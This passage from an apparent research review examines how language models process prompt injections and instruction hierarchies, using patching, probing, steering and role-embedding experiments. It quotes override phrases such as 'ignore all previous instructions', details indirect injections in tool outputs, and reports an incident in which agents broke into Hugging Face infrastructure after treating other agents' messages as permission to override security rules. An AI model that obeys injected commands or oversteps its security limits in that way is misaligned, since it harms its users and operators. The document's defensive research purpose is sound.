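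Measurements that ignore the user's request are most at risk. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used two popular text classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, to separate the two versions of their emails, and the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. A classifier trained on such claims of approval might do better, since the versions are worded differently, but no classifier could tell from the email alone whether a claim is true. Exposure probes have a related problem if their clean training examples contain few legitimate instructions. Gupta and Tembey point out that a detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones may be responding to instruction-like content. A role probe can identify the source of a text correctly without showing whether the user wants the agent to act on it.

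The view doesn't undermine measurements that relate the text to the request, such as the three-way classifier of Jia and colleagues. It also doesn't undermine patching and steering experiments that test what makes a model obey, because that question doesn't depend on whether the model should have obeyed. A fair test of a probe meant to detect illegitimate commands would keep the email fixed and change only the user's request, as in the ACME example. The probe's reading should change when the right action changes, and stay the same when the user only rephrases the request.

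## Where in the network obedience is settled

The views differ on timing. Role confusion would happen while the model reads the injected command, whereas a failure to act on a registered command would happen later, as the model prepares its reply. Activation patching at different layers and tokens can help distinguish the two.

"Later" can mean a later layer or a later token. Information about the injected command moves over many layers to the prompt's last token, where the reply begins.

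### Patching the last token, layer by layer

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Rui Wen and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The system prompt told each model to act as a customer service agent for an invented company, AcmeCorp, and to decline unrelated questions. User messages then tried to override this role, for example by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Qwen3-4B, the main model, obeyed 28% of 300 such attacks.

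At each layer, the researchers did the following:

1. They averaged the last token's hidden state over the runs in which the model had resisted.
2. They reran a prompt the model had obeyed and replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with this average.
3. They let the model write its reply and recorded whether it now resisted.

The flip rate is the share of obeyed attacks that the patch turns into resisted ones. In Qwen3-4B, patching did little through layer 18 of 36, but its effect rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at layer 24, with a flip rate of about 90%. A linear probe, by contrast, could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. In all five models, patches had no meaningful effect in the first 44% of the network, and their effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through.

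As controls, Wen and colleagues also inserted the average state from harmless questions, the average from obeyed attacks, and random noise of the same size. All three had much smaller effects at layer 24.

The obeyed attacks might also have been worded differently from the resisted ones. To rule this out, the researchers used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted under random sampling. Without a patch, the model resisted 57% of the time. Patching in the average layer-24 state from resisted runs raised this to 93%, while the average from obeyed runs left it nearly unchanged at 54%. Noise lowered it to 15%, a bigger change than the resisted average produced. The model is therefore sensitive to many kinds of change at layer 24, but the states from resisted runs make it more likely to resist.

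The same test shows that the outcome can remain open even after the model has read the whole prompt. A prompt produces the same hidden states each time the model reads it, so when one prompt leads to both outcomes, the difference must come from the words the model samples. For these prompts, the last token's hidden state determines only how likely each outcome is.

### Eight directions out of 2,560

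A hidden state in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers. To find out how many of them the patch needs, Wen and colleagues identified the k directions along which the last token's states vary most across obeyed and resisted runs. They then moved the state towards the resistant average along those directions only:

h′ = h + UUᵀ(μ − h)

where h is the state in the obeyed run, μ is the resistant average, and the columns of U are the k directions. Suppose h = (4, 1, 3) and μ = (0, 5, 2), and the chosen directions are the first two coordinates. The full patch would produce (0, 5, 2), while the restricted patch produces (0, 5, 3).

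At layer 24, patching one direction gave a flip rate of 33%, four gave 63%, eight gave 81% and 16 gave 89%, compared with 90.5% for the full patch. In a slightly different version of the test, eight chosen directions reached 85.7% and eight random ones 38.1%. Qwen3-32B needed 64 directions to pass 80%, but its full patch reached only 81.3%, and eight directions gave 72.5%.

Yu and colleagues found something similar with their edits based on hijacked and resisted Slack runs. Using eight directions instead of one lowered attack success only from 21.8% to 19.5%. But the single direction from Slack barely lowered attack success in the office environment, from 31.2% to 30.5%. A few directions may be enough to change obedience in one setting but may not be the ones that affect it in another. An unpatched model may also use other information that these edits don't change.

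### Where the effect shrinks

The result depends heavily on which attacks are used. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3-4B on the AcmeCorp attacks, on two public collections with more varied wording, and on the study's main set of indirect injections.

| Layer | AcmeCorp attacks | Varied public attacks | Indirect injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
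| 16 | 15.5% | 3.3% | 16.0% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 12.2% | 28.7% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

On the varied attacks, the patch flipped 11 of the 90 obeyed cases (12%) at layer 24, compared with 1.1% for random noise. It flipped nine at each later layer, so the results support a difference between early and late layers but hardly single out layer 24. The averages came from the same two collections as the tested attacks, so a mismatch between the two sets doesn't explain the low rate. Averages from the AcmeCorp attacks did better, at 18.9%. On two more uniform public collections, the flip rate at layer 24 was 66% to 70%, compared with 13% and 32% for noise.

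The indirect injections are closer to what agents face. The researchers hid commands in simulated search results on 300 topics, and the model obeyed in 150 of 600 runs. Patching in the average of the resisted runs had the most effect in the last layer, where it flipped 43.3% of outcomes, but random noise of the same size flipped just as many. Wen and colleagues suggest that the resisted runs cover so many topics that averaging them blurs the difference between resisting and obeying, and the patch mostly changes the topic.

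This explanation was tested on a smaller set of indirect injections, 44 of which the model obeyed. At layer 24, patching in that set's own resistant average flipped 15.9% of the obeyed attacks, while patching in the average from direct attacks flipped 95.5%. The late layers can therefore respond to a suitable patch during an indirect injection too.

But the better average comes from runs in which the model declined a request, and the patched runs also ended in refusals. An agent that handled the injection well would ignore the command and finish the user's task. The patch may trigger refusal regardless of how the model represents the command's authority. Inserting states from harmless questions doesn't rule this out, since the model has no reason to refuse those.

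The effect was also weaker in other kinds of model and in agent tests. Qwen3-4B's peak flip rate was 21% with written reasoning switched on. A larger Qwen model that activates only part of its network for each token reached 6%, compared with 4% for noise. In agent tests on Mistral-7B, patching either the prompt's last token or the token that began the attacker's action did no better than noise at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents reach the decision over many generated tokens, although their AgentDojo sample contained only ten obeyed attacks.

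Yu and colleagues got single-token patches to work in an agent. They paired Slack runs in which the agent was hijacked with runs in which it resisted, matching the user task and the form of tool output. Copying the last-token state from a hijacked run into a resisted one at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B raised attack success to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered attack success in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. Closely matched pairs avoid the blurring that comes from averaging over topics, which may explain why this worked and the Mistral patches did not. However, the swap copies the whole state, which may include a tool call the model is already about to make.

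### Why early patches at the last token do little

The same delay appears in choices that involve no attack. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B pairs of ordinary requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and swapped the last token's state. The swap had almost no effect through layer 14 but changed the chosen tool in all 100 pairs at layer 18.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that changing a single verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", made Qwen3-8B answer in text instead of calling a tool. Patching the verb's hidden state in the early layers restored the tool call. In later layers, patching the last token's hidden state had this effect instead, and at layer 24 it restored the call every time.

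Patching the last token at early layers probably fails because most of the relevant information hasn't reached that token yet, and later attention still brings it over from the unpatched tokens. The weak effect through layer 18 therefore doesn't show that the command's authority is still undecided at that depth. The model might already represent it at the command's own tokens, which Wen and colleagues did not patch. They also found that most of the signal at layer 24 comes from earlier layers. Replacing the output of layer 24's attention heads alone flipped 21.4% of cases, as did replacing the output of its feed-forward network alone.

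Yu and colleagues tested edits at layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B on 96 AgentDojo runs, where attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time without an edit. Editing the injected command's tokens lowered this to 28.1%, and editing the last token lowered it to 31.3%, while the same edit at a random token left it at 83.3%. A change to the command's tokens at layer 20 can affect the reply only if later layers attend to those tokens, so much of the command's influence must still pass through attention after layer 20.

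This also makes a single edit easy to bypass in a long run. In runs of three or more steps, editing the last token at layer 24 left attack success at 84.1%, compared with 38.6% at layer 20. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered attack success over all 96 runs to 32.3%, compared with 54.2% for the last token alone. Chen and colleagues reversed about a third of hijacks by blocking attention to the injected text in middle-to-late layers, but only 14% by blocking it in early layers and 11% in the last ones.

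### Predicting the outcome before the reply

A probe that detects an attack is little help in predicting whether the model will obey it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that predicts, before the model replies, whether it will follow an ordinary instruction. The direction predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, but was close to chance on new types of instruction. Steering along it improved instruction-following by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The direction was also closely tied to how the prompt was phrased, so it doesn't seem to control obedience in general.

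When instructions conflict, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found signals of the model's decision in early layers. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that hidden states predict whether the model will follow the system or the user. In AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish hijacked runs from resisted ones using a direction that separates instructions from data. Its AUROC was close to chance at layer 8 but 0.817 at layer 12, several layers before their last-token swaps had their largest effect. The result at layer 12 may only mean that some attacks are worded more persuasively, which a probe can detect before the model settles on a response.

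### The signal in Llama 3.3 70B

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, studied malicious instructions in tool descriptions, the text that tells a model what each tool does. They had 50 cases, each with a malicious version and a harmless one of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, they moved the last token's state from one version to the other and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with

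shift = cos(p, p_source) − cos(p, p_recipient)

where p is the patched run's list of probabilities, the other two lists come from the unpatched runs, and cos measures how similar two lists are. A positive shift means that the output moved towards the run that supplied the state. The shift was near zero at layer 32 of 80 and about 0.09 at layers 48 and 64, in both directions. At layer 16, it was negative. Syed and Yasaei conclude that the model has a causally active signal that linear probes miss because its encoding is not linear.

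The experiment is stronger evidence for the late effect than for the conclusion about linear probes. Within tool descriptions, linear probes separated malicious from harmless prompts with 93% accuracy at layer 48 and 91% at layer 64. They failed only when the researchers trained them on user messages and tested them on tool descriptions, or the reverse, with 50% to 60% accuracy at those layers. The model may use a different linear direction for each channel. Patching the whole state can't test this, because it transfers both linear and non-linear signals.

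The behavioural effect is also small. The malicious and harmless versions led to different first tokens in only six of the 50 cases. The patch switched the token in five of these six cases in one direction and in all six in the other. Because the two versions differ in content, the signal could concern maliciousness in general and have little to do with whether the model will obey.

Yu and colleagues also found little transfer between channels. A direction they learned from simple tool outputs lowered the success rate of similar attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory.

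### Tracing an injection with attribution graphs

To build an attribution graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a simplified copy made of features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. The graph shows how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the next token in a single run. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature to test whether it affects the output.

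Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applies this to Qwen3-1.7B. In one run, an injected command pushed the model towards a second tool call. Suppressing one feature at the last token made the model ask the user whether to carry out the command, but the researchers couldn't tell what the feature represented. Other important features were also active at the start of an earlier, legitimate tool call, so the model may partly have been repeating a pattern. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because many attacks failed even though all 544 prompts in the set included an earlier legitimate call.

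Agents may also have a general bias towards calling tools. Gong and colleagues found that, for neutrally worded coding requests, Qwen3-8B put an average probability of 85% on starting with a tool call. This high probability came mainly from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a call. The bias may make a model more likely to follow an injected command that asks for a tool call, even if the model gives the command's author no special authority.

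In another Zenity example, adding a "title" field to the tool result stopped an attack that had worked. A feature at the last token, which favours "I" as the next word, became strongly active, and suppressing it brought the harmful tool call back. The researchers could not trace the feature back to the title, because the connection ran through parts of the model that their simplified copy doesn't capture.

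When the same injected command appeared in a user message instead, without tools, changing last-token features no longer had an effect. Changing three features at the word "confirmed" in the message made the model return the instruction to the user instead of following it. These are selected examples from a very small model, but they show that the last token isn't always the best place to change the outcome.

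### What late control implies for the four views

Role confusion can occur even if late layers control obedience. If the model misidentifies a command's source while processing the command, attention could carry that error to the last token many layers later. A patch in late layers could then make the model refuse a command that it still represents as the user's. A better test would place the same command in two of Ye and colleagues' frames, one with high Userness and one with low, and swap only the hidden states of the command's tokens between them. If swaps in early layers changed obedience, the model would be determining much of the command's authority while processing those tokens.

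The knowledge–action gap seems to fit the patching results best, but the evidence for it is weak. An attack is detectable long before last-token patches can prevent obedience, but the same delay appears in the choice between weather and calculator. The early signal may also be little more than recognition of familiar words. At layer 1, Wen and colleagues' detector caught only 13.3% of attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking digits. At layer 24 it caught all of them, though an attacker who optimises against that detector can cut its detection rate by about half.

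A comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after instruction training gives better support for the gap view. A probe at layer 1 separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly in both versions, yet the model obeyed 65% of attacks before the training and 28% after it. The training changed how the model responded to attacks that were already detectable.

The results favour the narrower version of the attention view, in which obedience depends on many heads in the middle and late layers. Replacing the attention output of layer 24 alone had a limited effect. None of the patches shows that the model obeys the command receiving the most attention, because they change what a state contains regardless of the attention that produced it.

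If the contextual view is right, we should also expect control late in the network, because the model must combine the command with the user's request before it can judge whether the two fit. But in the AcmeCorp attacks the command always conflicts with the system prompt, so the experiment can't distinguish a judgement about context from a general tendency to refuse.

Yu and colleagues came closer by using a direction that separates commands to carry out from material to process. Swapping only the part of the state along that direction changed which tool the model called in 82% to 98% of the weather and calculator pairs at layers 18 to 22, and in none up to layer 16. However, the user had authorised both requests in every pair. A pure authorisation signal would be the same for both, so swapping it should not change the tool. The direction therefore probably also carries information about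 which tool to call.

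## Whether training on an instruction hierarchy builds an internal boundary

Companies train their models to rank instructions by role. If this training built an internal boundary, the model would represent text from different roles differently, and its later layers would use that difference to decide which instructions to follow. But the training might only teach a model to refuse whatever sounds like an attack.

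### How hierarchy training works

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed the first training method of this kind. They sorted lower-ranking instructions into two groups. The first group, aligned instructions, fit what the higher-ranking message asks for, and the model should follow them. To teach this, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread the parts over the system and user messages. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as it would to the whole request.

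Misaligned instructions conflict with the higher-ranking message or are unrelated to it. The researchers trained the model to respond as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue. For example, if the system message asks for a Spanish translation and the text contains a command to print "execute_function()", the trained model translates the command. For web pages, the researchers treated every instruction as misaligned.

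Robustness rose by up to 63% against attacks in general, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data, such as jailbreaks. They concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy. But the injections in the training data always came in the lower-ranking message, so a model that ignored injection-like wording in any message would have done equally well in training.

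Wang and colleagues tested whether instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to treat the same line differently depending on its role. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that followed the published recipe, then gave it system prompts with rules about what to refuse, such as requests for specific investment advice. They added a line telling the model to ignore these rules, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where the model should obey it. Before the training, the model refused 100% of the time when the line was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. Afterwards it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so the line's role made almost no difference. The test used only 50 prompts, and OpenAI's own data may have taught more than this reconstruction did.

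### Models that side with the user

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicting instructions, using constraints that a program could check. For example, the system message asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. When the prompt contained only one constraint, the models satisfied it 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the models satisfied the system message's and not the user's in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o-mini) of cases on average, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29.9%.

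The models could rank two instructions when the ranking was in plain words. When the constraints were labelled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and the user message specified which one had priority, Llama-3.1-70B obeyed the right one 79.7% of the time, compared with 14.2% when only the system and user roles distinguished them. For Claude the figures were 77.7% and 20.3%.

The two GPT-4o models showed some sign of hierarchy training. They almost never sided with the user when they mentioned the conflict, but one mentioned it in only 12% of its replies and the other in 2%. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four types of conflict and tested it on two others, the gains were inconsistent.

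These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, all six models preferred lowercase to capitals, whichever role asked for it. Each constraint appeared in the system message equally often, so a model that ignored roles and always followed the constraint it preferred would still obey the system message half the time.

### The System Authority Delta

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Enrique Balp-Straffon and colleagues supply the missing comparison. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain English, and tested eight models. In the conflict condition, one constraint is in the system message and the other in the user message. In the control condition, both are in the user message. The System Authority Delta is

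SAD = S − F

where S is the share of conflicts in which the model follows the system message, and F is the share in which it follows the same instruction at the start of a user message that contains both.

Suppose models A and B both obey the system message in 60% of conflicts. Model A follows the same instruction only 40% of the time in the control condition, so its score is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. Putting the instruction in the system message made model A more likely to follow it. Model B follows it 75% of the time in the control condition, so its score is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, and it would have followed the instruction more often in the user's message.

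| Model | System Authority Delta |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Every model satisfied single constraints at least 94% of the time, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the spread in scores. Gemma-3-27B scored near zero because its chat format has no system role and puts system text into the user's turn. The model pointed out the contradiction in 34% of its replies but showed almost no preference for the system instruction.

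The wording of the user's message mattered most for the models with the lowest scores. When the user told the model to ignore all previous instructions, both Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B still followed it in most cases.

A negative score may reflect where the instructions are placed rather than the model giving the system message less authority. The control condition puts both instructions in one message, whereas the conflict condition separates them and leaves the user's instruction next to the task. Laddha and colleagues found that such a separation alone makes models follow the earlier instruction less often. The Llama models may treat the latest message as the current request. A control with the two instructions in successive user messages would show how much of the score is due to authority.

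### Reading the winner and changing it

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of conflicts, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues asked whether its hidden states indicate which side will win. They trained probes on the prompt's last token. The best one predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at layer 26 of 32. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so chance is 0.5.)

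Any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the outcome somewhere before it replies, and some constraints nearly always win. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier on metadata alone: the pair of constraints, which of them was in the system message, and the style of each message. It scored 0.80. The gap between the two classifiers was similar on Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77).

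This gap probably overstates what the hidden states add. The metadata classifier gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't represent a preference like "always write in English", which favors the system or the user depending on which one asks for English. A classifier that combined features might score higher than 0.80.

The probes also don't seem to detect a general rule about rank. Probes trained on one category of constraint averaged 0.50 on the other categories for Qwen2.5-7B, which is chance, and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. A probe that detected that the system outranks the user should work whether the conflict is about language or formatting. These probes may mostly detect which constraint the model is about to satisfy.

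Steering can change which instruction the model follows, but the direction that best separates the two outcomes works poorly for this. Steering along that direction raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system instruction from 0.132 to only 0.156, while the average of four probes, one for each of four conflicts, raised it to 0.530. No single probe was as effective as the average. At a somewhat lower strength, the individual probes reached between 0.11 and 0.26, while their average reached 0.395.

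The fact that averaging helps suggests that the four directions share a component related to the system's authority. The results for individual conflicts are less convincing:

- **JSON or plain English.** With steering, the model obeyed the system 85% of the time when the system asked for plain English, but almost never when it asked for JSON.
- **Past or present tense.** Steering was just as one-sided, with 95% obedience one way round and almost none the other way.
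- **Bulleted or numbered lists, and "Hello" or "Greetings".** Obedience was above 65% both ways round.

For the first two conflicts, a direction that pushed the model towards plain English and one particular tense would give the same results without affecting authority. The scoring is also imperfect, since it counted one steered reply in the future tense as obeying a demand for the present tense. The evidence for a causal authority signal therefore comes mainly from the lists and the greetings, in one model.

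### The system message against social cues

Zeng compared the system message with other signs of authority in the same Llama model. In some of the 120,000 prompts, the system message and the user message contained conflicting constraints. In the rest, both constraints were in the user message, but one was attributed to a more authoritative source: a CEO instead of an intern, the journal *Nature* instead of a personal blog, or a majority of professionals instead of a minority.

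Zeng calculated how much each constraint's tokens raised or lowered the score of the reply's first word through the attention heads. The system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while a constraint with majority support contributed at least as much as its rival in 71.0%.

In 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of majority–minority prompts, one constraint raised the word's score while the other lowered it. Zeng counts this as the model detecting the conflict. Among these cases, the constraint that should have won raised the score in 10.9% of the system–user prompts and 71.7% of the majority–minority prompts. A written claim about who supports an instruction evidently influences this model more than the system role does, in line with what Ye and colleagues found for claims about who is speaking.

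By about layer 10, probes could predict which instruction the model would follow, with an AUROC above 0.89. The probe direction for system–user conflicts was almost unrelated to the directions for social cues. But on other models, probes for system–user conflicts barely transferred even between types of constraint, so the difference in directions doesn't establish that the model has one mechanism for roles and another for social authority.

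Zeng also tried to give the system some of the majority's authority by adding the difference between the average hidden states of the two kinds of prompt. On a question about the capital of China, this shortened the answer whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role. A general push towards short answers would also explain it, and a random vector shortened the answer too in one of the two cases.

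### Shortcuts that models learn instead of roles

A model can do well in training without learning roles if some easier feature always predicts the right answer. To find such features, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,300 attack-free examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. For example, the system prompt tells the model to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical".

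The trained Llama model resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%, but only 33% of two others. In one failure, it followed a user's request for a grammar check, a kind of task that resembled the system instructions in its training. Its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, because it had learned to treat certain tasks as commands whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training raised its resistance on the other two sets to 96% and 72%.

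The model's accuracy depended on the position of the main instruction. Adding a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before that instruction in the system message lowered accuracy on a simple attack from 100% to below 50%. Adding them after the instruction lowered accuracy much less. Changing only the position IDs, the numbers that give each token's place in the sequence, caused a similar failure. As the instruction's IDs moved away from the start, the score of the attacker's word rose and the scores of the correct answers fell. This resembles the position effect that Ye and colleagues found for system text.

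More training data can remove a known shortcut, but others may remain. Wang and colleagues instead made the role easier to detect by leaving a gap in the position IDs between the system and user messages. If the system message ends at position 8 and the gap is 512, the user's first token gets position 521 instead of 9. With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance from 33% to 62% on the first weak set and from 33% to 37% on the second. Gemma's rose from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The stronger signal helps, but the models still don't use it consistently.

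### Building the role into every token

Position gaps mark each token's role only indirectly. In a standard model, the word "send" has the same initial vector in a system message and in an email. Pant and colleagues base their formal analysis of injections on this assumption. Some researchers have changed the architecture so that the two vectors differ.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the token's role:

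input vector = token vector + role vector

The system, user, data and output roles each have their own vector. If "send" has the vector (3, 1) and the data role has (0.2, −0.5), then "send" in an email labeled as data enters the network as their sum, (3.2, 0.5). The model learns the role vectors during ordinary fine-tuning, and the software that assembles the prompt supplies the role labels.

After training without any attacks, Llama-2-13B with role vectors resisted an average of 66.4% of simple injections, compared with 50.6% for a model that had only special tokens between instructions and data. Resistance to the hardest attack, which fakes an answer to the original task and then sets a new task, rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. When the training data included attacks, the role vectors still raised resistance to new variants from 82.9% to 90.3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers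 limited protection against adaptive attackers.

Zverev and colleagues tracked such a signal through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared role vectors with ASIDE, their 90-degree rotation of data tokens, and with an ordinary model that had only special tokens and a written explanation of which text was data. At each layer, they used a probe to separate instruction tokens from data tokens. In the ordinary model, the probe became reliable only after several layers. With role vectors, it was perfect at the input but hardly better than on the ordinary model in later layers. With ASIDE, it was also perfect at the input and remained the most accurate of the three throughout. Role vectors also brought little or no improvement on most of the paper's attack tests.

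To counter a fading signal, *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025), also by Kariyappa and Suh, adds it again at every layer, using a separate set of role vectors for each. With three roles, this adds about 400,000 parameters to a model with 8 billion.

A probe's perfect accuracy at the input shows little by itself, because the rotation creates the difference there. Zverev and colleagues also trained a classifier at layer 15 to detect text that represents an instruction. It responded to 39% of the tokens in injected commands in the ordinary model and 15% in the ASIDE model. When they gave the injected tokens in the ASIDE model the unrotated vectors meant for instructions, the model obeyed almost twice as often, although the words were identical. This is good causal evidence that a role signal can affect obedience.

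How much it helps depends on the model. The table shows attack success on one set of injections, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Special tokens and explanation | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 43.7% |

The first Qwen3 figure varied widely between runs, but the contrast with Llama 3.1 8B is still striking. A probe can separate instructions from data perfectly at Llama's input, yet the model obeyed 41.3% of these injections. On a different set of attacks, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate on Llama from 13.6% to 4.1%. A very clear internal role signal can therefore help a model resist some attacks but not others.

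### Newer training methods

Training methods have also improved since 2024, and the best ones are designed to stop models from learning shortcuts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on tasks that are easy unless someone interferes, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, an attacker model writes a conflicting message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. A short program then checks the reply. To penalise needless refusals, some tasks include a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential, so the model can't succeed by refusing whenever a password is mentioned.

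Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human attackers who adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly less pleasant to use in ordinary chats, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

One result suggests that the model didn't learn the whole ranking. After training on OpenAI's hierarchy, which places a developer role between system and user, its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user. On conflicts between system and developer, it stayed at 0.86. The model may only have become more careful with users.

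Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, use pairs of instructions that each treat the other as data. For example, the system message might say to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Only the roles determine which instruction to carry out. The researchers also swap the instructions between the two roles, so the model can't learn to favour certain tasks. It could still learn to obey the first instruction, because the system message always comes first.

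Conflict resistance is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. A model that completes 60% of tasks with a conflict and 80% without has a resistance of 75%. Training on 9,544 examples with conflicts raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma-4-12B. The gains extended to injected commands in tool results and to other languages, although the training used only system and user messages in English. Memorised attacks cannot easily explain this, because the training examples look nothing like the tests. The researchers did not test attacks optimised against the trained models.

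They were partly motivated by a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

Another approach is to have the model reason about the hierarchy before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) took 7,192 prompts with constraints that a program could check and had another model rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. They then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that satisfied the system message's constraint. The system prompt included a hint to think about how the two messages relate and to put the system message first. The table shows scores on the conflict cases of IHEval.

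| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Qwen3-8B did not improve when rewarded at random, so the improvement depended on rewarding the right side. The newest model needed almost no training. Reasoning and a written reminder more than doubled its score without changing any weights, so it must already have been able to tell the two messages apart.

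*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels of authority instead of the usual three or four, using an objective that accounts for the severity of a violation.

Most of this work judges the training by the model's behaviour. *HIPO* (2026) also compares how much attention the prompt's last token gives to the system prompt in a trained model and in its base model. The paper uses this comparison to help explain why the trained model obeys better, but cautions that attention weights don't prove causation.

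### Absent, weak or growing

Ye and colleagues conclude from their role probes that tags provide "no reliable latent boundary". This is fair if the emphasis is on "reliable", but there is some boundary. Gemma-4-31B follows the same instruction far more often in the system message than in the user message, so its hidden states must contain some trace of the role. Even the ordinary model in the ASIDE experiments separated instructions from data after a few layers.

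Yu and colleagues' probes, which separated instructions from data, are weaker evidence on this point. The instructions in that test contained phrases like "Execute this request", so the model could recognise them from their meaning without using role tags.

In most of the small open models, the signal is present but weak, which can mean two different things. It may be faint, as in the models that Wang and colleagues improved with position gaps, and making it stronger can fix that. Or it may be clear but have little influence on behaviour, as with Llama 3.1 8B under ASIDE, in which case making it stronger can't fix the problem.

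It is less clear whether the boundary grows with scale. In the Gemma-4 family, the System Authority Delta rises with model size, from −0.03 to +0.19 to +0.45. But Llama-3.3-70B scores only 0.03 higher than Llama-3.1-8B. On IHEval, the trained Qwen3-4B did better than the untrained Qwen3-14B with the same hint. Training seems to matter more than size, and the larger Gemma models may also have had better hierarchy training.

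There is strong evidence that training improves obedience to the hierarchy, including in situations unlike the training examples, but much less evidence that it does so by strengthening an internal boundary. The goal–goal models would be good candidates for a direct test, because their training data contains so few clues about what an attack looks like. Researchers could train role probes on Qwen3.5-9B before and after the training and apply them to the same injected commands. If the training had strengthened the boundary, the probes should score the commands as more like tool output afterwards, and replacing the commands' hidden states with those of the same words in a user message should make the model obey them again.

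## Whether detectors read the injection or its surroundings

Probing a model before and after hierarchy training is informative only if the probe detects what its designers intended. The same is true of the exposure probes behind the knowledge–action gap. Either kind of probe may instead have learned to detect the text's length, formatting or position in the conversation.

### Subtracting the conversation

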